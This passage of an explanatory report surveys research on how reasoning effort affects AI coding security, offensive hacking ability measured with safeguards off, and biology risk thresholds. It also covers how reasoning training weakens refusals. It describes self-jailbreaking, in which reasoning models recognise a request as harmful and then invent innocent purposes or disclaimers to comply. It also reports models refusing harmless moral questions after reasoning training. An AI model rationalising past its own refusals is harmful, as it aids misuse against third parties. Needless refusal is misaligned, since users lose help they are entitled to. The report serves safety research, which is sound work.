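By contrast, *A.S.E* (2025), an earlier academic benchmark, tested models on writing security-sensitive code inside real projects and found that slow-thinking configurations tended to do worse than fast ones. Its score combines security with code quality and stability, so a lower total may not mean less secure code. The finding still usefully qualifies Veracode's results, since real projects require more of a model than filling in one function.

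### Recognising a flaw and looking for it

Models can often spot a flaw they have just written. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to complete a function in a real C or C++ project, and the researchers varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure.

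The researchers then asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they had the knowledge to avoid most of these flaws but didn't apply it while writing. When asked instead to explain what they had written, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the experiment independently shows that the surrounding code mattered.

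Thinking doesn't automatically close this gap, because a model can use its thinking trace just to make the program work. In *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight reasoning model QwQ 32B had to write a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Its thinking trace covered the greeting but not what would happen if the name contained code. When told to write securely, it stripped the spaces from the name, which did nothing for security. Citing earlier BaxBench results, *SecPI* reports that reasoning models produce vulnerable code about as often as standard models by default, but can avoid flaws effectively when told to.

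They therefore trained QwQ 32B on 1,327 ordinary programming problems, with thinking traces that listed each program's possible flaws and ways to prevent them. The share of answers that were both secure and correct rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, another test that uses exploits, even though the requests didn't mention security. On BaxBench it rose from about 18% to 22%. The model already reasoned before this training, so the improvement came from changing what it thought about. The method also did better than PurpCode, a model trained to reason about both secure code and harmful requests.

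A general instruction to write secure code lowered the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on ordinary programming problems by 6.2% and 4.1%. More specific instructions can work better, but not reliably. In BaxBench runs for *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 17 of a model's 26 working programs resisted attack by default, compared with 23 of 27 when the model was given relevant security requirements. When an agent wrote its programs in a different web framework, the requirements raised the secure share of working programs from 75% (18 of 24) to 83% (15 of 18), but the number of programs that were both secure and correct fell from 18 to 15.

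A well-designed procedure can also replace some of the thinking. *SCGAgent* (Saul, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet secure-coding guidelines and tests to check that its programs still worked. Without built-in reasoning, this setup matched or beat reasoning models on security. It improved security by about 25% and kept nearly 98% of the original model's functionality.

Planning may not prevent security flaws, however, if nobody raises security during it. Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) compared the default and planning modes of three coding agents, running Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5. In planning mode, an agent proposes a design and asks for approval before it writes any code. Each agent built a document-sharing website once in each mode. All six versions let any logged-in user read everyone else's documents. The request hadn't said that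 documents were private, and nobody raised the question in any planning session, although the sessions covered matters such as which database tools to use.

Datadog found no meaningful link between planning and security, but with one run per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Its results do show how counting a scanner's findings can mislead. Composer 2.5's application had 29 findings without planning and 2 with it, but a separate review by Sonnet 5 found the worst flaw of the experiment in the planned version. Unless the operator set a secret key, the application used one written into its code, which would let an attacker pose as an administrator. Datadog also concluded that the wording of the request mattered more than the mode, but the experiment can't establish that because it used only one request.

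Agents often miss the security information they need because they are searching for something else. Yu and colleagues found that only 9% of agents' searches named a security concept. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in 27–36% of runs, even though they read at least 16 times as much code as the researchers' standard method supplied. Runs in which an agent saw and used the safeguard produced secure code 34.5% of the time, compared with 12.7% when the agent never saw it, though these runs may have differed in other ways. In a controlled comparison, adding one insecure example to the code shown to a model raised the rate of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still included. Higher effort can lead an agent to read more files, which could make its code more or less secure depending on what those files contain.

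### Fewer simple flaws, more code

Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* gives the most detailed figures on how reasoning effort changes the faults in code. It tested GPT-5 at four effort levels on more than 4,400 Java tasks. Unlike Veracode's comparison, it used the same model throughout, and because its tasks are self-contained, its results depend less than FrontierCode's on how an agent explores a project. But Sonar used its own scanner, and "minimal" effort isn't the same as turning thinking off.

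| GPT-5 effort level | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed (543 with tests) | 75.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Lines of code | 490,010 | 561,325 | 611,112 | 727,154 |
| Issues per passing task | 3.90 | 3.88 | 4.57 | 5.50 |
| Injection and path traversal, share of vulnerabilities | 20% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Poor input/output error handling, share of vulnerabilities | 30% | 51% | 36% | 44% |
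| Control-flow mistakes, share of bugs | 24% | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| Concurrency errors, share of bugs | 20% | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Cost of the run | $22 | $47 | $64 | $189 |

GPT-5 wrote 48% more code at high effort than at minimal effort. Total cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53%, but complexity per line barely changed. The scanner found about 27 issues per thousand lines at both settings. Longer thinking therefore didn't make each line worse, but it gave maintainers more code to read and more issues to fix for the same job.

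The types of fault changed too. Injection and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, almost disappeared. Sonar argues that subtler problems replaced them, such as poor handling of errors when reading or writing data. But the figures are shares of each setting's vulnerabilities, so when one type disappears, the others' shares rise. Removing only the injection and path-traversal flaws would raise error handling's share from 30% to 37.5%.

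The percentages allow a rough estimate of the number of vulnerabilities. The smallest totals that fit are 60 at minimal effort, 49 at low, 59 at medium and 73 at high. If those are right, injection and path-traversal flaws fell from 12 to 0 between minimal and high effort, while error-handling flaws rose from 18 to 32. Sonar's most severe category had 21 vulnerabilities at minimal effort, 6 at low, 17 at medium and 22 at high. These counts don't support Sonar's claim that more reasoning steers the model away from severe vulnerabilities, at least beyond low effort. With so few flaws in more than 4,400 tasks, some of the changes are probably due to chance.

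The evidence for subtler bugs is somewhat stronger. Concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, nearly doubled as a share of all bugs. The drop in control-flow mistakes, such as a wrong branch or loop, would explain only a small part of that increase. Sonar attributes it to GPT-5 attempting more complicated, multi-threaded solutions at higher effort. That is plausible, but the post doesn't test it by checking whether the simpler programs avoided these errors.

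Thinking probably reduces well-known flaws that have a standard remedy, such as injection. Shaw's on-and-off test supports a modest overall benefit, and Sonar's figures suggest which flaws disappear. There is much less reason to expect thinking to help a model infer a rule that nobody stated, such as who may read a document. More effort can also produce more code, and therefore more faults. In Sonar's test, most of the benefit came between minimal and low effort. High effort cost four times as much as low effort, passed only 1.3 percentage points more of the tests, and produced 42% more issues per passing task.

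## What thinking adds to dangerous technical ability when safeguards are off

Knowledge of security flaws is useful to attackers as well as programmers. The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested could identify most of the flaws in their own code when asked to review it, and an attacker could ask the same agents to exploit those flaws. Evaluators test how much harm a model could do with such knowledge by giving it a simulated target, or by having specialists plan an attack with its help, and scoring the results. They usually run these tests with safeguards off, without the model's refusals or any outside filters.

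### Measuring ability without refusals

A model that declines a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Refusals lowered the scores on several of Anthropic's biology tests, so the company took some of its results from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had no safeguards. The StrongREJECT score combines whether a model answers with the quality of its answer, while a test with safeguards off is meant to measure only the quality.

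Safeguards can also change which model answers a request. Most versions of Claude Fable 5.1 pass requests flagged by its filters to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Anthropic instead tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters, with its safeguards off. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when safeguards were bypassed, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, but Opus 4.6 at max effort lost only 7.7%. Tests with safeguards off are therefore a fair guide to what a strong model could do if its safeguards failed.

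Some tests run with safeguards off still leave some refusals in place. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws in real software and scored whether they could turn each one into a working attack. Developers switched off their outside filters, but the models still refused some tasks, as they had learned to do in training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 times and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 declined 23 times, so their scores may understate their ability.

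### Why long tasks should gain more

Recalling a fact takes one step, and a model that never learned the fact can't produce it by thinking for longer. An attack on a computer network takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

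Small chances of failure add up over many steps, as they do over FrontierCode's blockers. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. Suppose thinking raises $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99. The success rate then rises by four percentage points on a one-step question, but from 19% to 72% on a 32-step task. A failed step need not end a real task, because a model can notice the failure and try something else, but this also takes thought and time.

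A model can recover from a mistake only if there is some way to detect it. A program either runs or crashes, so a model working on a computer gets quick feedback on whether an idea worked. In biology the check is often a laboratory experiment, which a model can't run by thinking. According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, the gains from extra computing appear strongest where agents can check their own work, and may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable.

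McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this across several subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, scores rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The gain was 15.5 points when the model learned after each attempt whether its answer was right, and 8.3 when it didn't. A larger token budget can therefore help with short questions too.

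### One model with a larger budget

The most direct evidence comes from giving the same model more tokens or more time. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results on private hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions had. Models could solve about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

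The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points for 25 times as many tokens. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

The AI Security Institute also expresses ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The institute reported that one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the smaller budget, the best models' horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, new models would take about a year to match the sixfold increase that this model got from the larger budget.

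Across the hacking and programming tasks that the institute studied, doubling the time a task takes a human multiplied the tokens required by about 1.6 to 2. No model that the institute tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have scored every model as unable to complete the attack.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether these gains had stopped. On 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Mythos Preview at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one, probably because Sonnet 4.5 couldn't complete the remaining steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of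 10 attempts in April and was still improving at 100 million tokens.

*ExploitGym* has similar results for time. With two hours per task and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview wrote 157 working exploits, GPT-5.5 wrote 120 and Opus 4.6 wrote 15. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

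They then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task, again without the defences. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview kept producing more well past two hours and hadn't clearly levelled off by the end. The overlaps reported in the paper imply that all the models together had solved 190 different tasks in two hours, and the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. Mythos Preview must account for nearly all of the 49 additional tasks, though it may have solved some of them because it had another attempt, not more time.

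Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on a version of the test with 869 tasks and the same two-hour and six-hour limits. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which makes this comparison less reliable than one with an independent judge.

Encouraging a model to continue had a smaller effect. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 marks for progress towards a full exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 up to 300 turns. In half the runs, the testing software prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early without a full exploit. The model averaged 12.61 marks in those runs, about 7% more than the 11.80 it averaged in the others. It completed a full exploit in 222 of all 410 runs.

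None of these experiments separates the effect of thinking from the effect of acting, a weakness they share with the effort curves for coding. A token budget covers everything a model reads and writes, including commands and their results. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in their main experiments at a high effort setting, with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, whatever the total budget. The hacking tests used a very similar procedure. The curves therefore probably show the benefit of taking more steps, with some thought before each, more than the benefit of thinking longer about any single step.

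### What newer models can do

Comparisons between models show larger differences but say less about their cause. Anthropic gave three of its models the same two tests with safeguards off:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 245 | 221 | 131 |
| OSS-Fuzz: trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 17 | 13 | 4 |

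The Firefox test starts from crashes that an earlier model found in Firefox 147. The model has to decide which crashes are useful and develop one into a working exploit. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would limit the damage in practice, and Mozilla has since fixed the flaws. OSS-Fuzz is harder because the model has to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints about where it might be, and then exploit it. Even Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit for only about 2% of the test's roughly 830 starting points.

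The three models were almost equally good at finding flaws, with the newest slightly behind, but they differed in how often they could complete an attack. The Firefox results show the same pattern. Opus 5 got at least halfway in 87.2% of trials but completed an exploit in only 52.4%, about three-fifths of the trials that got that far. Mythos 5 got halfway in 90.0% and completed an exploit in 88.4%, nearly all of them. We would expect this if the stronger models were more reliable at each step, because each step depends on the ones before it. But their reliability could come from better knowledge as easily as from better thinking.

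On the capture-the-flag challenges, McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently and used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. Newer models therefore don't necessarily succeed by working for longer.

In late 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network was the hardest the institute had built, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*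 (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions partly favoured the attacker, because the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Astra's results still show a large increase in ability over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of that increase came from thinking.

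The security company Irregular found a similar gap. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The AI Security Institute found that the growth in time horizons over the past year looks about 60% steeper when models are given 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A test with a small token budget can therefore miss much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

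### Anthropic's thresholds for biology and chemistry

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known biological and chemical weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need.

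Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly as a precaution. It says nobody can be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold, but Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models Anthropic had already classified this way. The model's virology scores also support this classification. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It met every criterion for only 1 of 10 targets on a separate test of designing DNA fragments, though Anthropic doubts that this test is a good guide to what would work in practice.

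Some of the evidence relevant to CB-2 is also impressive. In one exercise, each team had 16 hours to devise, with the model's help, a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

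Mythos 5.1 also did well on a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. The model received measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences, predicted the scores of others and designed new ones. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Biology and chemistry specialists planned scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model gave specific information that saves an expert time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert in these exercises has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

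The specialists found that the model combined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and that it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It presented optimistic plans and revised them only when someone objected. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of papers, and some of its precise figures were guesses. People without the relevant expertise often failed to catch such errors, so the model could not replace an expert.

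Anthropic says that better prompts and supporting software reduced these problems somewhat, but the shortage of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge persisted. The specialists mostly used the helpful-only version, whose faults may have been more pronounced than the final model's, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the verdict. It restricts some legitimate but risky biology research on Mythos 5.1 even though it doesn't place the model at CB-2.

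Evidence about extra thinking is less direct for virology than for hacking. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, differences that Anthropic doesn't consider meaningful. This is only weak evidence that thinking adds little on a test of specialist knowledge, because Anthropic wasn't comparing thinking on with thinking off.

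The RNA task comes closer to comparing budgets. Anthropic ran it once with limits of two hours and one million tokens, and again with 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the longer version, and earlier models did better on nearly all of them. But in the longer version the models also received eight graded reports on previous attempts, so they may have improved by learning from those rather than working longer. The data also let them test their ideas, which an open-ended plan for a new weapon would not.

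### A small reasoning model built for code

Strong hacking results from the largest models don't mean that every model trained to reason about code is dangerous. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes a thinking trace before it answers. Because anyone can download such a model, Meta asked whether releasing it would add to the risks from models already available. It compared Code World Model with three others, one of which, gpt-oss-120b, also reasons before answering:

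| | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a thinking trace | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
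| Exploit-writing tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two reasoning models scored lower than the other two on the multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, but did about as well or better on Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges. That fits the idea that thinking helps more with tasks than with recall. However, the reasoning models completed fewer steps on the practice machines, which is evidence against that idea, even though Meta supplied the missing result whenever a model failed a step. The models also differ greatly in size, with Qwen3-Coder having 15 times as many parameters as Code World Model. These results therefore can't show what thinking contributed.

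Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at every practical challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Meta chose the 15-minute limit because more time produced almost no additional successes. Opus 4.6 had also stopped improving early on ExploitGym, which suggests that a larger budget helps only if a model is already good enough to use it.

Code World Model scored at or below the level of the other three models on chemistry and biology. Meta rated its risk as "moderate" in both areas and released it. But the tests left the models' trained refusals in place, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general advice instead of attempting a hacking challenge. Meta also assumed that a malicious user would not retrain the model, which is a big assumption because anyone can alter it.

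Its comparison models had also fallen behind the best open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute analysis in which newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks. Code World Model's low scores are good evidence that this release added little risk, but not that open-weight reasoning models in general are weak at hacking.

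## How training for reasoning weakens refusals and how safety training restores them

Meta's tests of Code World Model assumed that no malicious user would retrain it. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a developer trains a model to reason about mathematics and code, even if none of the training data is harmful. Researchers have measured large drops in refusals in open-weight models after such training. The size of the drop depends on how the developer trained the model, and a small amount of safety data can prevent most of it.

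### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A model uses the same parameters to solve math problems and to refuse harmful requests. Training on worked solutions changes those parameters to make the solutions more likely, without checking whether the model still refuses. Each training example is a request followed by a full attempt to satisfy it, so a model that sees thousands of these and no refusals may learn to attempt every request.

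The type of example seems to matter more than the subject. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, further trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 altered models. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Two datasets of general instructions each raised it by a median of 22 points, and a dataset of short coding requests raised it by 15. Mathematics word problems and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the word problems.

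One plausible reason is that general instructions teach a model to begin every reply by helping, while word problems teach it a narrow task. The data for reasoning models may have a broad effect for a similar reason, since a long thinking trace shows the model a way to approach any request, including one it should decline.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that refuses less may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and help anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They fitted each probe to the original model and then applied it, unchanged, to the altered versions. They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

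$$d' = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Dividing the altered model's $d'$ by the original's gives the share of the separation that survived.

At the last token of the request, all 138 models kept between 97% and 113% of the separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer starts, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the requests that a model went on to help with had moved furthest.

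The models with weakened refusals still represented harm internally, but this representation was less strongly linked to refusal. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, these models kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. A monitor that reads the internal state at that point could therefore keep working after a customer retrains the model. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

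Cao and colleagues also trained their models only to imitate example answers, and they made no claims about how reasoning models behave. They ran the same training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had complied with 44% of harmful requests before this training. The signal at the end of the request remained, but after training on the instruction datasets the model almost stopped writing thinking traces, so its refusals before and after weren't comparable.

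### Self-jailbreaking

A reasoning model can recognise in its thinking trace that a request is harmful and still comply. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three sizes of s1, two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. The reasoning models complied with 60–95% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the comparison models complied with fewer than 5%, although the reasoning training had covered subjects such as mathematics, science and code.

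In many traces, the model wrote that the request was harmful and then added an innocent purpose the user had never stated. It might assume that someone asking about payment-card theft was a security professional testing a shop's defences, or that the question was for a story. In other traces, it imagined a benefit from helping or speculated about legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model itself produces the kind of excuse a user might give to get past its refusals. The phrases common in these excuses didn't appear in the training data for s1.1, so the model hadn't simply copied them.

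The models could usually identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95–99% of the time.

In the compliance figures, an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 2 out of 5, which a mostly unhelpful answer could reach with one useful detail. Yong and Bach also fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, which is short for these models. The rates would probably be lower under a stricter standard, but neither choice is likely to explain the whole gap between 5% and 60%.

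To find out what had changed inside s1.1-7B, the researchers identified two directions in its internal state, one associated with complying and the other with perceiving harm, and measured how far the model's state lay along each. At the end of a harmful request, the original model scored strongly negative for compliance and s1.1-7B scored strongly positive, so some of the damage was present before the reasoning trace began.

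Self-jailbreaking sentences in the reasoning trace, where the model makes an excuse for complying, increased compliance further. Across 102 cases labelled by hand, such a sentence raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the changes were only −0.2 and +0.1. Since everything before the sentence was the same, this is good evidence that the excuse caused the shift. Refusals also returned when the researchers artificially restored the model's perception of harm after the excuse.

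This is consistent with the finding that the signal of harm survives, because Cao and colleagues measured the signal before the model had written anything, while Yong and Bach followed it through the trace. The signal can be present when a reasoning model reads the request and then weaken as the model writes.

### How common self-jailbreaking is

Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking sentences behind 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher share in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful requests, and divided each trace into awareness of the risk, analysis of the risk and choice of response. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed came after the model had recognised the harm, and for DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%.

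Most of the difference may come from the definition of self-jailbreaking. Mao and colleagues also count traces that justify a harmful answer on the grounds that it will include a warning. These made up 57.0% of R1's self-jailbreaks, while 40.9% reinterpreted the request as innocent and 2.1% involved faulty logic. Excluding the warning cases, self-jailbreaking would account for about 40% of R1's unsafe answers (0.937 × 0.430), which is within Yong and Bach's range. The two teams used different prompts, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

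When a model attaches a warning to a harmful answer, it has already detected the harm but responds as if a disclaimer were enough. Better detection would therefore do little, and the model instead needs to learn when to withhold an answer.

### Refusals lost and refusals never learned

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with chat models from the same families, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For refusals, they compared chat models with versions distilled from R1. The safety score, the share of harmful prompts that a model didn't help with, fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled versions. Across the whole study, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%.

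The distilled models weren't made from the chat models they were compared with, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation destroyed three-quarters of the refusals. DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter version from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas Kini and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had received general training as an assistant. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested both Qwen models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B complied with 62.6% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 14.3%. Because its starting point refused so little, a distilled model could refuse far less than the chat model even if distillation removed no refusals.

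A distilled model that doesn't refuse is unsafe for users whether it lost its refusals or never had them, but the difference determines what the developer should do. If the starting model never learned to refuse, gentler reasoning training won't help, and the developer has to add safety training. It is also unclear whether the two distilled models in Yong and Bach's study started from models that had learned to refuse. s1.1-7B did lose refusals, because it began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to refuse, and ended up complying with 80.2% of the StrongREJECT prompts.

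Reasoning training can also make a model refuse harmless questions more often. Kini and colleagues asked models whether everyday actions were morally wrong. The chat models refused 0.5% of these questions, compared with 15.8% for models trained by reinforcement learning, 32.0% for distilled models and 82.7% for models trained to imitate thinking traces. Some of these refusals were probably failures to answer in the required form. The smallest s1.1 model refused every question, but it refused none once the prompt included five worked examples. The larger s1.1 models still refused most of the questions with the examples.

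### Why reinforcement learning may do less damage

The s1 models learned by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of an example answer more likely. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Cho and colleagues compared how the two methods affect refusals.

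They also offer a mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning should be safer. Suppose a model can take several paths $r$ to an answer, and path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$. Training aims for a high success rate but includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is

$$p^{*}(r) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

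where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that depends only on its success. If safe and unsafe paths succeed equally often, the factors don't favour either kind and the model stays as safe as before.

Suppose a model takes a cautious path half the time and a reckless one the other half, and set $\beta$ to 1. If both paths always earn the reward, the split stays at 50–50. If only the reckless path earns it, that path's weight grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.72, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. There is no obvious reason why a reward for solving mathematics problems would favour recklessness, but a reward for pleasing the user might.

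However, this argument assumes that training can adjust the answers to one request without affecting the others. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them, and neither the reward nor the penalty applies to harmful requests that never appear in training. The mathematics is a reason to think reinforcement learning might leave refusals intact, but it can't guarantee this.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 24.8. But the first average includes models that hardly refused at the start, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which became somewhat safer. The more relevant cases are the models that had already learned to refuse. Their results on the largest set of prompts were less reassuring:

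| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

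The changes in the two smaller models could be due to chance. The larger model's rise of 5.8 points is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, although the same model changed little on the four smaller sets of prompts. Reinforcement learning did much less damage than imitation, but Cho and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that it avoids the trade-off altogether. The comparison included only two imitation-trained models, and the training problems and the amount of training also differed.

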